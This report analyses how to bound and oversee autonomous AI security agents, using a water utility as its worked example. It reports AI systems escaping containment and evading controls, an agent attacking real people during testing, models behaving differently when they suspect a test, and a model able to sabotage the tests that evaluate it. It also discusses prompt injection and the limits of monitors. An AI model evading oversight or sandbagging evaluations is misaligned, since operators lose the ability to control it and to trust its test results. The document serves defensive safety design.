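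*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes having a language model judge ambiguous cases, since written rules can't anticipate everything. The paper does not test the idea, which brings back a component that an attacker's text can mislead. This is safer if the model can only refuse a request or refer it to a person, and can never permit what the rules forbid.

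The fourth layer is the rate limit of three isolations an hour, which keeps a faulty or hijacked agent from shutting down the office all at once. But an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening could still isolate 180 computers in the 60 hours before Monday morning, so the utility also needs a cap on the number isolated at one time, say five. Both limits must count every copy of the agent and every helper agent it starts, or each new helper could isolate more computers. An attacker may also use decoys to exhaust the limits before the real attack.

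If the request passes, a fixed script carries it out. The agent supplies only the computer's name and never holds the administrator's password, so it can't add commands of its own. Before isolating the computer, the script should confirm that the request is still current, because an analyst may have already cleaned the computer. If the agent names the wrong computer, the script will isolate the wrong one even if it works perfectly.

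The script, not the agent, then records the action in a log that the agent can't alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The log doesn't prevent harm at the time, but it lets an analyst reconstruct events later, even if the agent gives a false account of them. The log can still have gaps, because an agent's tools may act outside the part of the network that the organisation monitors.

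The last layer is rollback. An analyst can reconnect the computer in the morning, or the isolation can expire after an hour unless somebody renews it. Rollback can fail if nobody has tested it, or if the agent has also locked the accounts of the people who would carry it out. Automatic expiry also lets a real intruder back in if nobody responds.

A hijacked agent can get through all seven layers by requesting an action the rules permit. If the layers work, though, the attacker can do only what the rules permit. In this example, the attacker can isolate five computers, and the system keeps a record of how it happened.

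### Why the size of a mistake matters more than average accuracy

Limiting what an agent can do makes each mistake smaller, which can reduce losses more than using a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one agent is wrong once in 10,000 actions but can isolate all 400 of the utility's office computers at once. A second agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions but can isolate only three. If each wrongly isolated computer costs the utility $1,000, the worst mistake costs $400,000 with the first agent and $3,000 with the second. If every mistake were the worst possible, the average loss per action would be $40 with the first agent and $3 with the second.

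A limit on the size of a mistake matters even more when somebody plants evidence to make the agent fail, because it is then the main protection left. A limit is also easier to test than an error rate. The utility can have the agent request a fourth isolation and see whether the system refuses, but it would need tens of thousands of recorded decisions to show an error rate of one in 10,000.

Being able to reverse an action limits how long its damage lasts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats reversibility as the most important property of an action because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversing an action doesn't always undo its effects. Reconnecting a server won't bring back the orders that customers placed elsewhere. The reversal must also be fast enough for the system involved. Restoring a billing computer in ten minutes is fast enough, but if an operator can't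 see a filling tank for ten minutes, it may overflow.

The largest demonstration of these points was a software failure that involved no AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers' Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

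CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started and couldn't download the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, often one by one, which made the update very slow to reverse for customers.

Most of the seven layers would not have helped. The update came from the genuine supplier through an authorised channel, and it passed CrowdStrike's checks because of an error in the checking tool. Earlier files of the same type had worked without trouble, so there was no past failure to prompt caution. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it sent files like this one, which describe new attack methods, to everyone at once to save time.

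A staged release sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other computers would have waited an hour longer for protection against the new attack method. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

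The utility can do the same with its agent's patches by installing them first on three or four of its 400 computers. The first group has to resemble the rest, because a test on four new laptops won't show that a patch disables the old computer that runs the billing printer. Some faults appear only after days, so each stage has to last that long to catch them.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a device that blocks an unsafe action whatever command it receives. At a pumping station, a pressure switch wired directly to the motor can cut the power when the pressure gets too high. The switch has no network connection, so neither the agent nor an intruder can change its limit remotely. A limit stored in a controller that engineers can reprogram over the network gives weaker protection. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report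 that covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls.

Interlocks protect only against dangers that engineers foresaw. The pressure switch would keep the main from bursting, but it would do nothing if the agent lowered the pressure while firefighters were using the hydrants. A matching low-pressure limit is harder to set, because heavy use during a fire also lowers the pressure.

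The utility can also block the agent's commands physically. The agent only needs a copy of the data from the pump-control network, which the utility can send through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in one direction. The agent could then display a proposed setting, and the operator would have to enter it. This takes the operator a minute and prevents a hijacked agent from reaching the pumps through that link. The operator could still enter a bad setting on the agent's advice, so the pressure switch is still necessary.

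An office network has few physical limits that could constrain an agent. The closest equivalent is a list of computers that the isolation script is barred from touching, but the list is itself software, and software has flaws that security agents are good at finding. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during internal tests, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them. An organisation therefore has to patch and test the limits as carefully as the systems they protect.

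### A second agent as reviewer

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They would require several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. A second agent adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

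Ghanem expresses this with a model from research on software reliability. For a given case x, let b(x) be the chance that the first agent makes an error and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

P = mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero if their failures are unrelated.

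Suppose the first agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewing agent misses 10% of errors on average. If their failures are unrelated, one error gets through per 1,000 cases. Now suppose that all of the first agent's errors fall in the hardest tenth of cases, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewing agent misses 55% of errors in those cases and 5% in the others, which still averages 10%. Now 5.5 errors get through per 1,000 cases, even though neither agent's average accuracy has changed.

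Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, ρ. This is the share of the first agent's errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of test errors from an independent source that the reviewer misses. A value of 1 means the failures are independent. In the example, ρ is 55% divided by 10%, or 5.5. The utility could estimate ρ by planting known errors, and would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

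Similar models are likely to share errors because they learned from much of the same public text, and some descend from the same earlier model. Models from different suppliers may still share a training history. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

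Combining different agents and models still helps. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, Ron and colleagues had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of a program. Voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. These experiments tested programs, not containment decisions, and Ghanem only hypothesises that the same pattern holds across security work. Tsegai and colleagues' three-agent design ran on one model and missed few attacks, which suggests that a reviewer similar to the agents it checks can also be useful if it has a different job and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert.

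Text planted by an attacker is a more direct threat, because a log entry that misleads the first agent may also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer is safer if it looks up the evidence itself and never sees the first agent's explanation. Fixed software is safer still for checks it can perform, such as whether a computer is on the exclusion list, but it can't check whether the list is right. Ghanem argues that people should decide that, because any automatic check compares an action with a rule, and somebody has to decide what the rule should achieve.

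### Stopping an agent

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models across its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a monitoring model watches the reasoning and actions of the model in training and sends the system the identifier of any job that should be stopped. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't.

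The delay occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. This is the same stale-approval problem, but it lasts for seconds. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

Thirty-five seconds is a long time for an agent with broad access. At two commands a second it could issue 70, and a single command can delete a database or change a pump setting. Refusing further output doesn't end a program the agent has already started, so the utility would also need to stop any scripts still running and cancel the agent's credentials.

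Under the utility's limits, however, the agent could isolate at most three computers in those 35 seconds, so a strict rate limit makes it much less important to stop the agent quickly.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor has decided to intervene. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a restricted training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. At two commands a second, an agent could run 18,000 commands in that time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, and that a kill switch failed. In July, the UK AI Security Institute contained an agent's unsanctioned activity roughly an hour after detecting it by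 stopping the tests and isolating the machines, OpenAI reports.

A failure in the control system can also stop the agent. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. That is sensible for research jobs, where a stop mostly causes delay, but at the utility an intruder could switch off the defence by attacking the control system. The utility could have a simple fixed rule take over when the agent stops, such as disconnecting any office computer that tries to reach the pump network.

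Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. Before one outage at OpenAI, a protective circuit breaker had paused some changes to how the company assigned computing capacity, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several services' computers offline. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. After a halt, the utility should therefore discard the agent's waiting requests and let it reassess the network.

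Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services rely on separate shutdown procedures. A utility that rents a model needs its own shutdown mechanism on its own network. Ghanem recommends timing the shutdown in regular drills and keeping the mechanism independent of the model, because an attacker who has compromised the model may also have compromised every check that runs on it.

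### Schemes for setting a level of autonomy

Limits vary by action, and several schemes help organisations set them. Ghanem's scheme has five levels of autonomy and sets a maximum level for each action.

| Level | What the agent does | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | At most supplies information | Always available | A person investigates and acts |
| L1, advisory | Proposes, and a person decides and acts | The result is hard to check independently, and the possible harm is high or attackers can influence the evidence | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
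| L2, approved | Acts after a person approves | The possible harm is high or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Isolating a live system that has no automatic rollback |
| L3, bounded | Acts alone within set limits while a person can veto | The action is easy to undo or check, and too urgent for review | Blocking an address for a limited time |
| L4, full | Acts, and people learn later or not at all | Undoing it is fast and automatic, harm is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate alerts |

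An action can also run at L3 if it meets all but one of the L4 conditions. The table is based on consequence, reversibility, urgency, whether an independent check exists, and exposure to attackers. If an action is urgent but outside the set limits, the agent is not allowed to take it at all.

Three human roles go with the levels. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor watches the agent, adjusts its limits within policy and can stop it. An accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 or L4 and answers for the results. Some decisions always stay with people, including whether to widen the limits, replace the model or switch off a control.

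The scheme is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Ghanem gives ranking alerts as an example of L4, but attackers can write much of what an alert contains, so ranking arguably fails the last condition. Closing alerts is even harder to place. A strict reading puts it at L1, which would bring back the workload the agent was supposed to remove. Ghanem also leaves organisations to decide what counts as high or low, and reports no new experiment. Physical systems need separate treatment, according to Ghanem, because many of their actions can't be undone.

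In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) focuses on recording the decision about how much autonomy to give an agent. Each security workflow gets a row in a table that lists the agent's autonomy for each kind of action, the person who answers for it, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under strict policy, and 39% said they used it informally with no policy.

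The expiry date is useful because permissions tend to outlast the reasons for them. A network changes, the supplier replaces the model, or the employee who understood the arrangement leaves. If a permission lapses unless somebody renews it, neglect reduces the agent's autonomy. But the table restrains an agent only if somebody puts each row into the software that checks requests. Even then, a busy manager can renew rows as carelessly as a tired analyst approves alerts.

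For critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight:

- full automation, for routine operation and for reactions faster than people can manage, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds;
- a human on the loop, for steady operation and predicting maintenance needs;
- a human in the loop, for decisions such as restoring service, where a mistake could cause major harm;
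- a human in command, who sets the goals and limits for the AI during a crisis.

An organisation may use several of these modes at once. The first mode conflicts with Ghanem's top level, because balancing a power grid is consequential and not always easy to reverse. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this mode if the system's design and safeguards assure safety. A utility can often avoid the conflict by assigning the fastest reactions to fixed devices, such as its relief valve, instead of an AI agent.

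### The utility's three actions

The following table applies Ghanem's levels to the utility and adds an owner and an expiry rule like Zeltser's. The numbers are illustrative. Each permission would also lapse after six months or when the model changes.

| Action | Level | Limit | Owner | Withdrawn if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a staff account | L3 | Five accounts at a time, for two hours each; never an administrator, an operator or anyone on call | IT manager | The agent locks an excluded account, or an unlock fails |
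| Isolate an office computer | L3 | Three an hour and five at a time; for the engineers' computer, only its link to the pumps, for 15 minutes | Head of security | A reconnection test fails, or the agent gets past a limit |
| Change a pump setting | L1 | One-way data link; an operator enters the setting; a pressure switch caps the result | Head of plant operations | Operators accept planted bad proposals, or the link proves not to be one-way |

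Under Ghanem's rules, an agent can lock accounts only up to L3, which requires somebody who can veto. Locking an account does little harm and is easy to undo, but attackers can fake the evidence for it. The utility has no security analyst at night, so it could give the pump operator a button that stops the agent and releases its locks. The operator wouldn't have to judge each lock.

If an agent's action is easy to reverse, it may not need prior approval, as the engineers' computer shows. Isolating that computer too late or for too long could be expensive, but cutting only its link to the pumps for 15 minutes avoids most of both losses. The agent cuts the link at once and alerts the analyst on call, who decides whether to extend the cut. If the analyst doesn't answer, the link is restored and the intruder can use it again, so the utility has to judge whether 15 minutes is long enough to wake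 someone.

Pump settings stay at L1 even though a hardware switch limits the worst outcome. Moving them to L2 would save the operator some typing, but the agent would need a connection that can send commands to the pumps.

### What the limits cost, and where they fail

Somebody has to keep the inventory, exclusion lists and rules up to date. If that takes one day a week at $60 an hour, it costs about $25,000 a year, compared with about $526,000 for a reviewer on duty around the clock. For a small utility, limits are therefore much cheaper than approval, as long as the people maintaining them know the network.

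A more serious drawback is that the limit applies equally to false alarms and real attacks. If malware infects 60 office computers, the agent can isolate only three in the first hour without approval, and the other 57 must wait for a person. A higher cap would shorten the wait but let an attacker provoke a larger outage. The utility could instead prepare one larger action, such as cutting the whole office off from the internet, and let the person on call trigger it with a single decision.

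Least privilege also works poorly when a task needs broad access. An agent that patches every computer needs administrator rights on every computer. An agent investigating an intrusion may have to read any mailbox or log, and could miss the intruder with less access. The utility can limit the patching agent's access at any one time by granting it rights to ten machines, then to the next ten once the first group works. A hijacked patching agent could then still install harmful software on ten machines rather than 400.

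For investigations, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. The reading agent sees the attacker's emails but can't change anything. It passes a few fixed fields, such as a computer's name and a type of threat, to an agent that never sees the emails. Instructions hidden in the emails can't easily pass through those fields, although a misled reading agent can still name the wrong computer. The reading agent also has access to a lot of private data, so it should not be able to send anything outside the organisation.

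Some jobs can't be divided in this way. Replacing the login system's master key affects every account at once, and restoring the main backup may overwrite everything staff have done since it was made. Any cap low enough to be safe would block these jobs entirely. They are rare, so the utility loses little by barring the agent from doing them, and requiring two people to approve each one adds little to the yearly cost.

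## How much evidence of reliability would be enough

The utility's limits cap the harm from one mistake, but the utility also needs to know how often its agent makes mistakes. An agent that has isolated a hundred computers without an error might still get one in fifty wrong. A longer error-free record would rule out lower error rates, and the length required depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

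### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of being wrong in every decision, and its decisions are independent. The chance that it gets n decisions in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given error rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, the utility can reject that rate with 95% confidence. The borderline case is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

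p ≈ 3/n

After 100 faultless decisions, the error rate could therefore still be 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million faultless decisions, or just over four years at 2,000 a day. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

The acceptable error rate depends on the cost of review. If a mistake costs $5 million, review and delay cost $25 per decision, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, running the agent unattended saves money only when 0.8 × p × $5,000,000 is less than $25, where p is the error rate. That means p must be below about six in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 480,000 decisions without a mistake, or 131 years for an agent that makes ten such decisions a day. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 760,000 decisions.

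With the same $25 cost and 80% catch rate, the utility needs roughly one faultless decision for every ten dollars at stake.

| Action | Loss from one mistake | Unattended operation pays below an error rate of | Faultless decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a billing clerk's account | $200 | 16% | About 20 |
| Isolating the clerk's computer | $1,000 | 3% | About 100 |
| Isolating the engineers' computer | $40,000 | 0.08% | About 3,800 |
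| Changing a pump setting | $2 million | 16 in a million | About 192,000 |

A few weeks of good work can justify letting an AI agent act unattended on ordinary office accounts and computers. Gathering enough evidence to let it change the pump settings unattended would take more than 50 years at ten changes a day.

### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. The critical systems of a civil aircraft must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what testing could show about such a target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and observers know nothing else about it, they should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without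 failing, they would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait much. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

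Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that backup versions of a program don't solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

Simulation could make a test of this size affordable. If a simulated decision costs ten cents, 480,000 of them cost $48,000, less than a tenth of what the utility would pay each year for a reviewer around the clock. But the result holds for the real network only if the simulated cases resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. Small differences can matter. Ghanem cites an experiment in which adding unrelated library functions to a program changed GPT-4's assessment of its security in about one case in four. Newer models may be steadier than GPT-4,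 but a tester would have to show that they are.

### Why security breaks the assumptions

The 3/n formula applies to cases that arise by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the case that fails. An agent may misjudge only one ordinary log entry in a million, but an attacker can practise against the same commercial model until they find such an entry, then plant it every night. Hired testers can attack the agent first, but 500 failed attempts limit the likely success rate only for attacks like the ones they tried.

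Decisions also come in groups. When malware spreads through an office, the agent may propose isolating 60 computers on the same evidence, and if it has misread that evidence, all 60 decisions are wrong. In the worst case, 480,000 decisions made in groups of 60 amount to only 8,000 independent trials. The error rate could then be as high as 375 in a million, 60 times the target.

Each model update restarts the count. At 2,000 decisions a day, the agent needs 240 days to reach 480,000, so it will never reach that total if its supplier replaces the model every two months. Even a correction can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that only a long run without failures can rule this out. The earlier record still has some value, since a new version usually resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method by its past successes, in which the chance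 of another success after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten good updates in a row, the next has an 11 in 12 chance of being good. The remaining 8% chance of a bad update is too high for the pumps but tolerable for locking clerks' accounts, where the agent can earn back its permission within days.

Suppliers could gather evidence much faster by pooling their customers' records. A thousand utilities with 500 decisions each would supply half a million. This would work only if customers reported mistakes they now keep quiet about and had similar networks. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. They also mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Pooled records are still the best evidence a small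 utility is likely to get, particularly for common office equipment.

### Agents that suspect a test

Another weakness of testing an AI model is that the model may recognise the test and behave differently. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows how much to discount a good result.

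The same uncertainty affects claims that models are improving. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both the institute and Anthropic found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of suspicion that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to a working network if training caused it, but may not if suspicion did.

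Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An agent's own account of what it would do is therefore poor evidence for a safety argument.

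Watching agents at work could make up for unreliable tests, but this is getting harder too. The institute has tracked the properties that let people or other AI systems catch an agent misbehaving. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. If monitors miss more mistakes, a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability, because some of the decisions recorded as correct may have been wrong.

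Developers now also use models to build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own test.

For routine security work, test awareness probably matters less than ordinary error. An agent that searches the wrong hour of a log will do so whether or not it suspects a test. But awareness matters a great deal for rare, deliberate overreach, such as switching off a monitor. If the agent recognises tests as tests, no number of passed tests can rule out such overreach.

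### Widening autonomy step by step

With graduated autonomy, an organisation lets an agent do more alone as the agent's record justifies it. The utility could do this for isolating office computers, at ten isolations a day.

The organization first runs the agent alongside its analysts without letting it act. The agent records which computers it would isolate, and the analysts work as before. This costs little and uses real data, but it measures how often the agent agrees with the analysts, who also make mistakes. When the agent would have isolated a computer that the analyst left alone, nobody learns what the isolation would have done.

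Next, the agent proposes each isolation and an analyst approves it. Mistakes do little harm if the analyst notices them, but the record of the agent's errors also depends on what the analyst notices. If reviewers catch only a share q of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n proposals with no error found becomes 3/(q·n). After 100 such proposals, the rate could be as high as 3.75% if reviewers catch 80% of errors, or about 22% if they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The utility therefore has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting some, before it can trust their record of the agent.

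Once the agent's record is good enough, it acts at once and an analyst reviews every case afterwards, which removes the harm caused by delay. The evidence also improves, because the agent's isolations now take effect and people notice the consequences.

After that, analysts check a sample of the agent's decisions. If they examine a tenth of the isolations and the error rate jumps to 1%, the agent makes about 1,000 decisions before a mistake turns up in the sample. That takes half a day at 2,000 decisions a day, but more than three months at ten a day. A small utility should therefore examine a larger share than a big company would, and count complaints as well.

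The utility also needs a rule for withdrawing the agent's permission to act on its own. If any mistake ends the permission, an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will lose it after about 1,000 decisions, even though the acceptable error rate for isolating the clerk's computer is about 30 times higher. It would be better to allow a few mistakes within a set period when the action can do little harm, and to withdraw permission after a single near miss when it can do serious harm.

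The institute applied this kind of rule to its own work when it paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5. Testing could resume once it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, rather than after a set time. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of these tests around the start of October.

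Parts of this approach have international support. In Singapore in 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a consensus on AI safety research. The consensus document lists validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. For AI that may affect people's mental health, it recommends a cautious roll-out in stages, like a clinical trial. It also acknowledges that the evidence behind the principles is uneven.

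### Utah's prescribing pilot

Medicine offers a worked example with published thresholds. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the three stages:

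- For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two doctors independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, over at least eight weeks, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person.

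To move up a stage, the system must agree with the doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be 0.6%. A system that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would have about a 60% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any of them. The agreement target is also loose, because a system whose prescriptions doctors would reject 10% of the time would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement, because the doctors review a prescription that the AI has already written.

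The thresholds can therefore identify a plainly bad system, but they can't show that serious harm is rare. The pilot is defensible mainly because its scope limits the harm. Acne is seldom dangerous, the treatments go on the skin, and a mistake affects one patient at a time. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill, or for an agent that can shut down a whole network.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, counts renewals separately for each class of drug. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in a class and a random tenth of those that follow, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in the first 250 puts the error rate for that class below 1.2% but proves little about other classes. The utility should likewise count account locks and isolations separately, since success at one is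 little evidence of success at the other.

Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* also lets the state withdraw permission by immediately removing a participant that breaks the law or the terms of its agreement.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a precise claim, which the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) requires because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to test, so the utility could claim that this version of the agent, on this network, can isolate up to three office computers an hour at a lower average cost than reviewing each one. The case then has to support every part of that claim, including the limit of three.

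A safety case can require much less testing because it combines the agent's record with limits on damage. For the action that could cost $5 million, suppose a separate pressure switch stops all but one in 1,000 of the agent's harmful commands. The loss now happens only if the agent errs and the switch also fails. The agent's error rate can therefore be as high as 0.6%, and showing this takes 480 faultless decisions instead of 480,000. Showing that the switch is reliable enough takes 3,000 faultless tests, which engineers can run in a workshop because the switch is a simple device. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

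The calculation assumes that the agent and the switch fail independently. An attacker who controls the agent could break that assumption by choosing a harmful setting just inside the switch's limit, so the case must also show what the worst permitted setting would do. Engineers should also be careful not to overestimate the switch's reliability, particularly if it contains software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let designers assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

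AI companies have begun to make arguments of this kind about their own models. OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Some claims are about the models, such as that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Others are about containment and treat reversible and irreversible harm separately. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had a hidden flaw that affected all its behaviour. The report also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

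Such verbal estimates are honest, but a utility can't put "somewhat likely" into a cost calculation. Numbers would still leave some doubt, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, therefore expect expert judgement to remain part of any case for a system's dependability. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that an argument for a failure rate of six in a million is sound. If the argument is unsound, the system could fail every time, so a cautious reader has to allow for an overall failure rate of up to about 1%. More test runs of the same kind would barely change that figure, and an independent limit or a reviewer who finds the flaw in the argument would help more.

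### Who should judge the case

The supplier knows most about the agent and has the strongest interest in a favourable verdict. Outside reviewers are more independent but often see only what the supplier shows them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed none of its own conclusions, but a reader can't tell how many critical reviews such a right would prevent. METR expects different terms in future. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models, says that companies give outside evaluators access before a release voluntarily.

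Another AI model could read far more of the evidence than any person. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which may catch gaps in the argument but may also share the blind spots of the models under review. The Singapore consensus warns that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight once AI systems carry it out.

Expertise in the work matters as well as independence, and in Utah the two came into conflict. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The board considered itself best placed to judge the risk, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state declined to suspend the pilot and replied to the board's objections in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Reported incidents had carried at most a "minor-to-moderate"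 risk to patients. The department describes such pilots as 12-month tests to collect data, not as approval of the technology. That answer is reasonable if the test can do little harm, but it leaves open who decides whether the harm is small enough for the test to begin.

A small utility can't examine a model or run half a million trials, so it has to divide the judgement among several parties. The supplier can provide error rates from all its customers, and an outside evaluator with full access can check how the supplier counted them. The utility's own engineers can test the safety limits, for example by sending a dangerous pump setting to a disconnected controller. Its head of plant operations should be able to reject the case even if the security team is satisfied, because the security team may not know which office computer the pumps depend on.

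## Who can permit or forbid it: regulators, liability and insurers

Utah officials had to give written approval before an AI system could prescribe acne treatments on its own. Most countries require no such approval for security agents. If the water utility's managers accept the safety case for their agent, they can usually stop requiring human approval of its actions without asking anyone outside the company. Sector rules, contracts, liability and insurance limit that freedom, but most of them take effect only after something has gone wrong.

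Attackers can use AI agents without anyone's permission. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

### Two sets of joint advice

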